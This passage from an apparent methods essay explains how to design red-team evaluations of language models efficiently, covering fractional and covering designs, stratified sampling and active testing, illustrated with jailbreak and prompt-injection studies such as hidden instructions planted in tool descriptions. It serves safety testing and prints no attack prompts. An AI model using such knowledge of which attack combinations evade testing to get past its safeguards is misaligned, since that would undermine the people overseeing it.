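She should also reserve some calls to separate effects. At 45 calls per cell, the plan uses 16,200 calls. After the pilot, 2,360 remain, enough for 52 more cells. If attack 7 does surprisingly well in language 4 on model 5, she can use five of these cells to test the same attack and language on the other models, and ten more to test attack 7 on model 5 in the languages not yet tested with that pair. High rates in the first group would suggest that the effect comes from the pairing of attack and language, while high rates in the second would suggest the pairing of attack and model. If rates are low in both groups, the failure is probably specific to that combination of attack, language and model.

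### Many settings, or an irregular grid

Some evaluations have a dozen yes-or-no settings, such as whether the model can search the web. Chang and Li (2026) explain in *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* that these designs test up to N − 1 such factors in N runs, where N is a multiple of four. Twelve runs can therefore screen 11 settings, while the full grid would take 2,048. In one of their examples, pharmacists screened eight factors in a drug formulation with 12 runs, then tested three of them in a full factorial design.

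The 12-run design partially aliases each main effect with every two-factor interaction that does not involve that factor. Each main-effect estimate includes plus or minus a third of each such interaction, according to the documentation of *MOODE* (2024), a design package. With 11 factors, there are 45 of these interactions per main effect. A single interaction of 30 points would shift the estimates for the nine factors not involved in it by 10 points each, up or down.

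Real grids also contain cells that cannot be run. An attack that hides text in an image, for example, cannot run on a text-only model, and such gaps break the balance of a standard fraction. An optimal design solves this problem: the evaluator lists the cells she can run and the effects she wants to estimate, and an algorithm picks which cells to test. The usual criterion, D-optimality, makes the joint confidence region for all the effects as small as possible. She can also add conditions. *cvxoptdes* (2026), for example, can limit the correlation between main effects and interactions in a 12-run screen.

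Such designs can still be useful when a test is left unfinished. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) studied a system that looks up documents before answering, and ran only 167 of the configurations in its design. The missing runs removed one level of one factor, but the researchers could still estimate all the remaining main effects and the interactions between all 28 pairs of factors, though some interactions rested on very few runs. For pass-or-fail results, however, the best choice of cells depends on the unknown success rates, so the algorithm needs guesses of those rates from a pilot.

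A random selection of runs may do nearly as well as a balanced fraction when runs are plentiful. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) simulated 64 runs of eight two-level factors with no interactions. The mean squared error was 0.14 with a resolution V fraction and 0.16 when each factor was switched on or off at random. The paper notes that choosing runs carefully matters more when there are fewer of them.

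### Analysing passes and failures

Each response in a red-team test either succeeds or fails, so the natural analysis is logistic regression, which adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds:

log(odds of success) = baseline + attack + model + language

For the running example, this means estimating 46 coefficients (1 + 29 + 5 + 11) from 360 cells. She should also give each request its own random effect, because the same requests recur throughout. To look for an interaction, she can fit the regression with and without it and compare the fits. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) did this for 6,830 attempts to plant hidden instructions in the material that AI agents read, either in a tool's description or in the data the tool returned. Adding an interaction between the instructions' location and the 13 models improved the fit far more than chance would explain (a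 likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036 with 12 degrees of freedom).

An evaluator cannot freely add interactions to a fractional design. If she includes every language-by-model term in the 360-cell analysis, the regression cannot separate those terms from the differences between groups of attacks. Many statistics programs then drop some of the terms with only a brief notice, so she has to check which effects the printed estimates represent.

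Cells with no successes cause a different problem, because their observed odds are zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A few such cells do no harm, since the regression also uses data from other cells with the same attack, model or language. But if an attack fails in all 12 of its cells, no finite coefficient fits best, and the program may report a huge negative coefficient with a huge standard error. Firth's method prevents this by adding a small penalty. For a single cell, this amounts to adding half a success and half a failure, so 0 out of 55 becomes 0.5 out of 56, or 0.9%. A weak Bayesian prior has a similar effect. Leaving the attack out would be worse, because it would raise the average for every model. Neither method shows that a cell is safe, because 55 independent failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 5.3% at 95% confidence.

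### When only a few components can be active

Attackers often stack several disguises in one prompt, but a prompt with ten of them would confuse the model. Ordinary two-level fractions do not suit this case because they turn on about half of the factors in a typical run. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) develops designs in which exactly k factors are active in every run. The algorithm tries to use each factor, and each pair of factors, equally often.

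One experiment applied this approach to ordinary prompts for school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained three of 15 candidate instructions, such as "Think through this step by step", which makes 455 possible prompts. The experiment compared nine designs, each of which tested 21 prompts (4.6%) on 200 problems with Llama 3.1 8B. For three of the designs, a pilot of 800 calls, with one instruction at a time, helped tune the balance between the two aims.

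In all three tuned designs, telling the model to set up equations or draw a table appeared to lower its accuracy. In two of them, the "step by step" instruction and the instruction to solve each part separately appeared to help. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng then built two prompts from each design's results, one with the three instructions that looked best and one with the three that looked worst, and tried them on new problems. The model got about 83% right with no added instructions. For eight of the nine designs, the "worst" prompt lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points. The exception was a tuned design, the one that had fitted its own 21 results most closely.

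The "best" prompts hardly helped. The largest gain was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, and a randomly chosen design tied for second place with 1.1. Xie and colleagues attribute the random design's performance to luck, because its screening results gave little reason to trust it. But they ran each design only once, so luck may also have helped the tuned ones. The study supports using 21 prompts to find large effects more strongly than it supports tuning the design. Xie and colleagues attribute the small gains to the model's high starting accuracy, which left little room to improve. In red teaming, the starting success rate is often near zero, so components that help the attacker should be easier to find.

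Every prompt has three components, so adding one means removing another, and the estimates only rank the components against each other. Twenty-one prompts contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, so at least 42 pairs are never tested, and the tests would miss any attack that needs one of them.

### Stopping a balanced experiment early

A balanced design also combines well with early stopping. Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, asked DeepSeek's v4pro model for a proof in mathematical statistics, using prompts that varied in four ways. They wanted to know whether putting the description of the model's role after the problem, or including formulas, made a difference. They balanced two nuisance factors, the length of the prompt and the precision of the role description, so that these could not distort the answer. They ran the 16 combinations in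 eight batches, for 128 responses in all. Each response scored up to six points for steps of the proof, minus one point per 1,000 tokens.

The test checked whether the combined effect of the two main factors was below half a point, and therefore too small to matter. It measured evidence in the same way as before, as a gambler's fortune that had to reach 20 times its starting value. With the balanced design, the fortune reached that threshold after four batches. Three rival procedures used all eight batches without reaching a conclusion. An analysis of all 128 responses supported the early result, with an estimated combined effect of 0.29 points.

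This experiment used one exercise and one model. It collected responses for every combination, so it demonstrates early stopping but not the saving from running only a fraction of the grid. Yu and colleagues calculate that saving separately. For seven two-level factors, an orthogonal array of strength three needs 16 runs per batch, while the full factorial needs 128. Their method prevents two-factor interactions from biasing the estimates of main effects, but it does not estimate the interactions themselves. It also assumes normally distributed scores, and they leave pass-or-fail results to future work.

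### Do only a few effects matter?

A literature search in December 2026 found no red-team study that had chosen its cells with a fractional factorial or an orthogonal array. Red-team studies usually run a small full grid instead. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, crossed four tasks, four prompt styles and three sets of rules, and filled each of the 48 cells with 40 different cases instead of repeated seeds. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) crossed nine models, seven defence conditions and two test arms, and ran each of the 126 cells 40 times at a temperature of zero, where repeats are nearly identical. Most of those 5,040 runs could have been used to test new attacks or requests. *SINGED* (2026) combined small full grids with "slices" that vary one factor and hold the rest fixed. The slices cannot show how the factors interact outside the grids.

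Unfamiliarity may be part of the reason. Sage (2003) noted in *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems* that manufacturers had used orthogonal arrays for almost fifty years before anyone applied them to configuring software. There was a strong case for using them, since testing every combination of ten settings with four values each would have taken nearly sixty years at half an hour per test.

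A better reason for red teamers to hesitate is that fractional designs rely on effect sparsity, the assumption that a few factors drive the outcome, and usually on high-order interactions being small. In Sengupta's experiment, the largest interaction was about an eighth of the largest main effect, and the big gains were mostly additive. Even there, many small effects were real, so when Sengupta first estimated the noise from a single seed by assuming that most effects were zero, the estimate was about six times too high.

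Safety tests fit the assumption less well. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed six models, four scaffolds (the software that manages a model's prompts and steps) and four benchmarks in 60,112 runs. The scaffold's interaction with the benchmark was about 3.2 times as large as its main effect. For one model on one benchmark, changing the scaffold moved the safety score by 47.5 points. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* likewise found that the location of the hidden instructions had almost no average effect, even though it interacted strongly with the model.

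In the ten-language study, language accounted for 1% of the variance between cells, and the attack-by-model interaction for 13%. If an evaluator used the eight-run design on factors like these, the measured effect of language would mostly be that interaction. The half fraction would separate the two effects, but an evaluator using it would attribute the three-way interaction of attack, model and language, which accounted for another 9%, to the interaction of turns and system prompt.

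A resolution III design is therefore a poor choice for attack, model and language unless each effect averages over many pairs, as in the 360-cell plan. It is more defensible for screening a long list of minor settings, most of which probably do nothing, if the evaluator retests the ones that seem to matter. Balance has little value in a search for worst-case failures, which needs each risky combination to occur at least once. Covering arrays do this with fewer runs by giving up balance.

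## Covering every pair of settings at least once

The smallest balanced design for five two-level settings took eight runs. If the evaluator only wants every pair of levels to occur at least once, six are enough. As before, + stands for the cipher attack, model 2, several turns, Bengali and a protective system prompt.

| Run | Attack | Model | Turns | Language | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
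| 1 | − | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | + |
| 3 | + | + | − | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | + | − | − |
| 5 | − | + | + | + | − |
| 6 | − | − | + | + | + |

In any two columns, each of the four combinations of − and + appears in at least one row. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines a covering array of strength t as a table in which any t columns contain every combination of their levels at least once. Unlike an orthogonal array, it need not contain them equally often. Software engineers call testing with covering arrays "combinatorial interaction testing", or "pairwise testing" when the strength is 2.

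Covering arrays are designed to expose failures, and they estimate effects poorly. In the table, two of the cipher's three runs are on model 2, but only one of role-play's three runs is. If attacks succeeded 30 percentage points more often on model 2, the cipher's success rate would appear 10 points higher than role-play's even if the two attacks were equally effective.

### Why pairs might be enough

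If no failure depends on more than t settings, a covering array of strength t includes the conditions that trigger every failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, collected evidence that failures usually depend on only a few settings. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had reports detailed enough to show what triggered the fault. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of those faults, and none needed more than four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six.

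Pairwise tests did less well on other software. In a NASA spacecraft's planning software, they found over 80% of the bugs in two classes but only about half of those in the engine and interface. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that pairwise tests found between 50% and 97% of bugs across studies. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, and warns that even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

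These figures probably overstate the value of pairwise testing somewhat, because they count only failures that someone noticed and traced, and failures that need many conditions are harder to trace. They also come from ordinary programs, and the three-way interaction in the ten-language jailbreak study is a reason to doubt that pairs of settings explain nearly all failures in language models.

### When a covering array saves runs

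In the running example, a covering array would be no smaller than the balanced fraction. Each cell contains one attack and one language, so covering every attack-language pair takes at least 30 × 12 = 360 cells. The balanced fraction already covers every pair of settings with 360 cells. Covering every combination of three settings (strength 3) would require the full grid of 2,160.

Covering every pair takes far fewer tests than the full grid when there are many factors with few levels. Suppose the evaluator adds five yes-or-no settings, which multiplies the full grid by 32, to 69,120 cells. She can still cover every pair with 360 cells. Even if she chose the five new settings in each of those 360 cells by tossing coins, she would have about a 93% chance of covering every pair.

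Attack components are a natural case. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes many attacks as a core that carries the harmful request plus optional additions, such as a persona or an encoding. If there are 21 optional components, each present or absent, they make 2²¹ = 2,097,152 combinations. For k yes-or-no factors, Lawrence and colleagues give the smallest possible number of rows as the least n for which

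C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Seven rows can handle only C(6, 4) = 15 components, while eight can handle C(7, 4) = 35. So 21 components need eight prompts.

To build the array, the evaluator leaves all the components out of the first prompt, then puts each component in a different set of four of the other seven prompts. Any two sets of four out of seven overlap, so any two components appear together in at least one prompt. Because the sets differ, each component also appears without the other. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022), the documentation of a mathematics program, uses the same construction to make an eight-row array for 20 columns.

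However, the seven prompts would contain 12 components each on average. Few models could make sense of such a prompt, and one component that triggers a refusal could hide the effect of the other 11. If the evaluator allows only five components per prompt, each prompt contains 10 of the 210 pairs, so she needs at least 21 prompts. With three per prompt, she needs at least 70. An arrangement called a projective plane achieves the first minimum, and one called a Steiner triple system achieves the second.

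The problem is worse with a larger library. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that filter harmful prompts and responses, used a library of 148 attack components. The formula gives 11 prompts for a library of that size, but ten of them would each combine about 89 components. *BELLS-O* instead used 843 configurations, made up of single components, pairs and random larger combinations. It could include only a small share of the 10,878 possible pairs on their own.

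### Combinations that cannot run

Some combinations are impossible or meaningless, but deleting them from an array can also leave valid pairs untested. Suppose attack 7 hides text in an image and model 5 accepts only text. The 360-cell plan runs attack 7 on model 5 in languages 4 and 10. If the evaluator deletes those two cells, she never tests attack 7 in either language. If she moves both cells to another model, the plan still covers every pair that can run.

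With many such rules, she needs software to build the array. NIST says that such constraints are common in practice and that its algorithm lets users specify them. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools, including ACTS and PICT.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines t-way coverage as the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in a set of tests. This share can also measure how much an unfinished test has covered. The running example has 612 pairs, of which 360 are attack-language, 180 are attack-model and 72 are model-language. If the evaluator may have to stop halfway, she can order the cells so that the first 180 cover all the pairs that involve a model and half of the attack-language pairs, which is 432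 of 612, or 71%.

### A covered pair is not a cleared pair

The case for covering arrays assumes that a faulty combination fails every time someone runs it, but a language model may refuse a request 19 times and comply the twentieth. Cody and colleagues point out that testing a combination once may be inadequate when a model's outputs are random.

If a combination fails on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% after 58 attempts and 4.8% after 59, so the evaluator needs 59 attempts for at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The table applies this calculation to the 21 components, with one model and one language.

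| Most components allowed per prompt | Prompts needed to cover every pair | Calls at 59 per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8 | 472 |
| 5 | 21 | 1,239 |
| 3 | 70 | 4,130 |
| 2 | 210 | 12,390 |

For the 360-cell plan, 59 attempts per cell would take 21,240 calls, more than the whole budget. After the pilot she has enough calls left for 51 per cell, which gives a 93% chance of detecting a 5% failure rate in any one cell. If 100 cells had a 5% failure rate, even 59 attempts in each would miss about five of them. She should also use a different harmful request for each attempt, since results from different seeds on the same request are correlated. Repeats also can't reveal a failure that occurs only in a cell outside the plan.

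### What reduced test suites miss

Wan and Wang (2026) ran the full grid in *M3-Test* to measure what several reduced suites miss. They gave four small vision-language models 1,500 questions about images, after damaging the images in five ways (such as blur) and the questions in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. This makes 20 image changes, 20 text changes and 400 combinations per question, and 2.6 million responses in all. The questions were harmless and a failure was a wrong or badly formatted answer, so the study is about reliability rather than attacks.

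Testing one change at a time missed many failures. Qwen2.5-VL failed under at least one combination of two changes on 28.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without changes and under all 40 single changes. Only 0.5% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average would have made the problem look negligible. Wan and Wang then tried the 25 combinations in which both changes were at full strength. Of the questions that passed these too, 14.1% still failed on some other combination.

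The paper also compares ways to choose 25 combined tests per question. A pairwise covering array treats the type and strength of each of the two changes as four separate factors. It needs at least 25 rows because each row covers only one of the 5 × 5 pairs of types. The running example needs 360 cells for the same reason. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
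|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Ordered by failures of the other three models | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays beat random choice, but even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer vulnerable questions than testing the strongest changes first. The strongest-first order also covers all 25 pairs of types, and it does so first and at full strength, while many of the arrays' tests use milder changes. Many failures required particular strengths as well as particular types, and a pairwise array may not include these four-way combinations.

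The order based on other models' failures did best, but collecting that history from scratch would have taken 327,000 to 420,000 calls. That order makes sense for an evaluator who already has results from earlier models. An evaluator without them can start with the combinations she most suspects and use a covering array to make sure she tests every pair of settings.

Even with random sampling turned off, Wan and Wang reproduced only about 90% of the Qwen models' failures when they reran them. Fewer than 1% of matched passing tests failed on the rerun, so noise does not explain the gaps in the reduced suites.

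### Predicting larger combinations from pairs

An evaluator can try to predict the results of larger combinations from tests of smaller ones. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TestifAI*, did this for four image models and one text classifier. For each model, they took three kinds of change, such as blur or typing errors, each at six strengths including zero, which gives 216 combinations. They ran the 91 that involve at most two changes and trained a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) on the results to estimate the model's accuracy on the other 125.

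If changes acted independently, multiplication would be enough to predict their combined effect. A model with 90% accuracy under one change and 80% under another would have 72% under both. The random forest can also learn from pairs that depart from this rule. With early stopping, the method used roughly 60% to 80% fewer model runs than the full grid, and Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7%. The error reached 10.9 percentage points in the hardest region, where all three changes were at medium to high strength and the predictor had not been trained on any of the combinations.

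For the same number of tests, training on single changes and pairs gave better predictions than training on a random sample of the grid. But the method can fail when three changes interact in a way that no pair reveals. Arif and colleagues suggest running a few three-way tests if this seems likely.

The approach may transfer poorly to attacks. Blur has an order from weak to strong, so results at one strength help predict results at the next. Attacks have no such order, so results for attacks 6 and 8 may not help predict the result for attack 7. *TestifAI* also predicts average accuracy, and the *M3-Test* results show that many questions can be vulnerable even when the average is good.

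### Coverage inside the model

Earlier researchers applied combinatorial testing to a neural network's internal activity as well as its inputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes how *DeepCT* tracks the combinations of neurons that tests have activated and generates inputs to activate the rest. This takes a lot of computation for large models.

Researchers have disputed whether such coverage is strongly related to failures. Cody and colleagues studied coverage of input features by training a classifier on upright handwritten digits and testing it on rotated ones. On digits rotated 45 degrees, it classified 49% correctly when every pair of features in the image had occurred in training and 18% when at least one pair was new. But coverage correlated with accuracy only when the simpler features were combined with one that another neural network had derived from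 the images.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested neuron coverage on four language models in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. Adding 500 attack prompts to 1,500 ordinary ones raised the share of activated neurons in the attention layers by an average of 15%, while adding 500 paraphrases raised it by 3%. Another measure, which counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons, rose by 33% in both cases, so it could not be used to distinguish attacks from paraphrases.

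In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured test coverage using safety-related directions in a model's internal activity instead of neurons. They ran 100 harmful prompts through the model and extracted the 64 directions along which its activity varied most. One of their six measures is the share of pairs of directions that at least one test prompt activates together. This applies pairwise coverage to internal concepts rather than external settings.

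These measures were much less affected by irrelevant prompts than neuron coverage was. On one benchmark, adding harmless prompts raised neuron coverage by an average of 43%, while adding successful attacks raised it by 13%. The average of the six new measures rose by 3% for harmless prompts and 18% for attacks. The pairwise measure was weak on Qwen 2.5 because the original prompts had already activated practically every pair, so adding attacks could not raise it further.

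Coverage tracked successful attacks to some extent. Wei and colleagues took a pool of prompts in which 70% of the attacks had failed and ranked batches of them by how much each batch added to coverage. The first half of the ranking contained an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks with their three combined measures and 89 with neuron coverage. On a scale where a random order would score about 0.5, the combined measures scored 0.66 to 0.70 and neuron coverage scored 0.56. The advantage was smaller on Llama 2, where one of the combined measures found 74 successful attacks and neuron coverage found 72.

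The experiment shows that coverage can help find successful attacks sooner, but it does not show that few remain undiscovered once coverage is high. It also used older models with about 7 billion parameters. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so an outside evaluator cannot use it on a closed model. On an open model, the evaluator can compute coverage by running each prompt through the model without generating a response, then generate and judge responses only for the highest-ranked prompts.

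## Spreading runs where results vary most

Ranking prompts by coverage or suspicion helps an evaluator find failures, but to get an unbiased average, she still needs to know every combination's chance of being selected. Those chances can differ, so she can do more runs where results vary a lot and fewer where they barely vary, then weight the results to correct for the imbalance.

### Random and stratified sampling

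Suppose she wants the average success rate over all 2,160 cells and her own 100 requests, weighting every cell and request equally. Under simple random sampling, she draws a cell and a request at random for every call. The share of successes is then an unbiased estimate of the true average p, and its variance after n calls is p(1 − p)/n.

Suppose also that five of the 30 attacks succeed on 30% of attempts and the other 25 on 1%, whatever the model and language. Then 360 cells have a 30% success rate and 1,800 have a 1% rate, so the true average is 5.8%. If she spreads 20,000 calls at random across the grid, the standard error is 0.17 percentage points. If she instead runs 500 calls in each of 40 randomly chosen cells, it is about 1.7 points, because the result depends mostly on how many of the 40 happen to be 30% cells. That estimate is only as precise as one from about 190 calls spread at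 random.

In stratified sampling, she divides the cells into groups, or strata, and fixes the number of calls in each. She then combines the results by the size of the strata:

estimate = sum over strata of W × (success rate in the stratum)

variance = sum over strata of W² × S² / n

Here W is the stratum's share of all cells, n is its number of calls, and S is the standard deviation of a single result. For a stratum with success rate p, S = √[p(1 − p)].

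The simplest version is proportional allocation, in which a stratum with 17% of the cells gets 17% of the calls. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), a red-team study, used it to pick 200 prompts per attack type from a larger set, so that each category of harm kept its original share. Proportional allocation fixes the number of calls in each stratum instead of leaving it to chance. It is never less precise than simple random sampling, apart from a small correction for finite populations, by a textbook theorem that *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates. Making nine calls in every cell is also proportional allocation, with each cell as its own stratum.

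### Neyman allocation

She can usually do better by making the number of calls proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) credits this rule to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. In the example, the two products are

1,800 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 179 and 360 × √(0.30 × 0.70) = 165

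so the small stratum gets 165/(179 + 165) = 48% of the calls.

| Allocation of 20,000 calls | Calls in the 1,800 cells at 1% | Calls in the 360 cells at 30% | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 16,667 | About 3,333 | 0.166 points |
| Proportional | 16,667 | 3,333 | 0.147 points |
| Neyman | 10,411 | 9,589 | 0.113 points |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance by 41% compared with proportional allocation, so it would need 41% fewer calls to reach the same precision. Without the weights, she would overestimate the average success rate, because 14.9% of all her attempts would succeed under this allocation, against a true average of 5.8%.

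The rule follows from the variance formula. One more call in a stratum lowers the variance by about W²S²/n². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a call to the first would lower the total variance. The best allocation therefore makes the reduction equal everywhere, which means n is proportional to W × S. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the full derivation and shows that proportional allocation is best under a more cautious criterion, an error bound that uses no information about the standard deviations. If some attempts take more calls than others, the same argument makes the number of attempts proportional to W × S divided by the square root of the calls per attempt. An attack that takes 20 calls per attempt should therefore get about 4.5 times fewer attempts than one with the same W and S that takes a single call.

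The gain depends on some strata having rates near 0% or 100% and others having rates in between. If half the cells had a rate of 30% and half had 50%, the standard deviations would be 0.46 and 0.50, and Neyman allocation would cut the variance by only 0.2%.

A stratum with a low rate of harmful responses can still matter if it is large. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) includes a human audit of 4 million responses from a Best-of-N attack on a small Qwen model. Two judge models had scored the responses, and the researchers labelled 100 from each of five groups, defined mainly by the judges' verdicts. The largest group was the 3.8 million responses that neither judge had flagged. People could classify 96 of the 100 sampled from it, and they found 3 of those harmful. That rate of about 3% implies some 119,000 harmful responses, compared with about 29,000 among the responses that at least one judge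 had flagged. The 95% interval for the unflagged group's rate runs from 1% to 9%, so this group accounts for nearly all the uncertainty about the total. Neyman allocation would have given it about 92% of the labels, but equal numbers made more sense for the researchers' purpose, which was to learn how often each judge's flags were right.

### Estimating the standard deviations

Neyman's rule requires standard deviations that nobody knows before the test. Evaluators usually estimate them from a pilot, then use the estimates to allocate the remaining calls. The pilot in the running example covered only four attacks, so the evaluator needs a new one. She could make each attack a stratum and run it 60 times, drawing the model, language and request at random each time. That takes 1,800 calls, about a tenth of what she has left.

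An attack with a true success rate of 1% has a 55% chance of no successes in 60 attempts. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the rule would give it no more calls. Adding half a success and half a failure, as in Firth's method, prevents this by raising the estimated rate from 0 to 0.8%.

Rough estimates are otherwise good enough. If she guessed rates of 5% and 20% for the two groups of attacks instead of 1% and 30%, she would still cut the variance by 28% compared with proportional allocation. But if she got the two groups the wrong way round, the variance would be more than triple that of proportional allocation.

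*Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, points out that the first-stage results can also count toward the final estimate. This works if she drew them at random within each stratum. It would not work for the original pilot in the running example, because she chose those cells to be as different as possible. Simply pooling the two stages creates a small bias, since an attack that was unlucky in the first stage gets fewer second-stage calls to correct its estimate. She can avoid this by averaging the first-stage and second-stage rates with weights fixed in advance.

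She can also update the allocation after every call. *TS-Neyman* (2026) draws a plausible variance for each stratum from the results so far, then sends the next call where it would reduce the error most if those variances were correct. A stratum with few results has a wide range of plausible variances, so it keeps getting some calls. A bandit algorithm that maximizes successes would instead keep running an attack that always works, even though its results no longer vary. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) applies the same principle to judging, giving more repeated judge calls to the responses whose scores vary most.

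### Active testing

Strata treat all their members alike. Active testing goes further and gives each item in the pool its own chance of selection:

1. The evaluator lists every item she could test. In the running example, 2,160 cells with 100 requests each make a pool of 216,000.
2. A surrogate, usually a smaller model, predicts the target's loss on each item. Loss is a score for how badly the target does, and in red teaming it could be 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one.
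3. She draws an item at random, with a higher probability where the surrogate predicts a higher loss.
4. She tests the item, records the loss and the probability of having drawn it, and repeats until the budget runs out.
5. She averages the losses, with a smaller weight for items that had a higher chance of selection.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used an estimator called LURE, for "levelled unbiased risk estimator". After M tests from a pool of N items, it is

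estimate = (1/M) × sum of v × loss

v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where m is the item's place in the order of testing and q is the probability with which she drew it at that step. If all the remaining items are equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight v is exactly 1. In a pool much larger than the budget, v is close to 1/(N × q), so an item with twice the usual chance of selection counts about half as much. Similar weights help to estimate the chance of very rare outputs.

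The original version of active testing retrained the surrogate after each new label, which takes too much computation for large language models. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updated it. On four text-classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, this cut the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling, for up to 400 labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion. The method also worked when the surrogate chose the items without predictions from the target. A red-team evaluator would need that version, because she is trying to collect fewer responses from the target.

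### When the surrogate is wrong

LURE is unbiased however bad the surrogate is, but a bad surrogate can make its estimates extremely noisy. Suppose that 1% of the items in the pool succeed every time, but the surrogate predicts that they are safe and makes each one 50 times less likely to be drawn than under uniform sampling. In 2,000 calls, there is a 67% chance that the evaluator draws none of them, and her estimate then misses the percentage point that they contribute. Each one she does draw has a weight of 50 and adds 2.5 percentage points to the estimate. The variance from these items is about 50 times as large as under uniform sampling.

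Wrong labels cause similar trouble. In one comparison by Berrada and colleagues, which used film reviews, active testing with the larger surrogate did poorly. Of the 45 reviews on which the target had the highest loss, 75% had incorrect labels. Removing the reviews with high losses solved the problem. In red teaming, a judge's false alarm on a prompt with a weight of 50 would distort the estimate as much as a real success would.

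Berrada and colleagues also propose estimating the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their approximate 95% intervals for the error contained the true value 88% of the time. But resampling cannot reveal the risk from items the evaluator never drew, so in the example above the estimate would often look precise when it was a full point too low.

A common safeguard is to mix active sampling with uniform sampling. If she draws a fraction τ of the items uniformly, no weight can be much larger than 1/τ. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses 5% by default, which caps the weights at about 20. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best mixture for ordinary uncertainty sampling was typically 75% uniform, which caps them at about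 1.3. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) sets the mixture using estimates of the predictor's errors. On survey data with a poorly trained predictor, pure active sampling was less precise than uniform sampling, but this mixture was more precise than either. The paper proves that the mixture is never worse than uniform sampling, but only for large samples and with good estimates of those errors.

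Wu and colleagues also use the predictions in the estimate itself. They average the predicted results over the whole pool, then add a correction:

estimate = average prediction + average of (result − prediction)/(N × q)

The corrections remove the bias even when the predictions are bad, and good predictions keep both the corrections and the noise small. The best probability of selecting each item is then proportional to √[p(1 − p)], which is Neyman's rule with every item as its own stratum. The method matched uniform sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions when it used earlier models' results to make the predictions. Its confidence intervals are approximate and need large samples. A standard bound that holds for any sample size gave a margin of plus or minus 157 percentage points with 1,200 questions, which is useless for a rate between 0% and 100%.

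### Strata instead of individual weights

Berrada and colleagues' tasks had one-word answers, and the loss depended on the probability the target gave to the right word. Red-team targets usually write long responses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, studied tasks closer to red-teaming, where the model writes free text and software extracts an answer and marks it right or wrong. They adapted LURE in two ways, and neither version beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks.

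The first version measured the surrogate's uncertainty word by word. That measure rises when a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, even if it is sure of the answer, and modern models also tend to be overconfident. The second version measured uncertainty about the answer's meaning, but it failed too. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the weights, because the surrogate was often confident about questions that the target was unsure about.

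Their own method uses the surrogate only to form strata and divide the labels among them. The surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest go into four strata of equal size, ordered by how much the answers vary. The number of labels in each stratum is proportional to

(number of questions) × (√[c(1 − c)] + 0.75)

with at least one label per stratum. Here c is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, and it stands in for the target's unknown success rate. The method then samples at random within each stratum and weights the results by stratum size, so the estimate stays unbiased even if the surrogate is useless. It needs the target's answers only for the sampled questions, so it saves target calls as well as labels.

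With 70 labels, the method cut the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues also counted how many labels each method needed for the same precision:

| Benchmark | Surrogate and target | Uniform sampling | Strata | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
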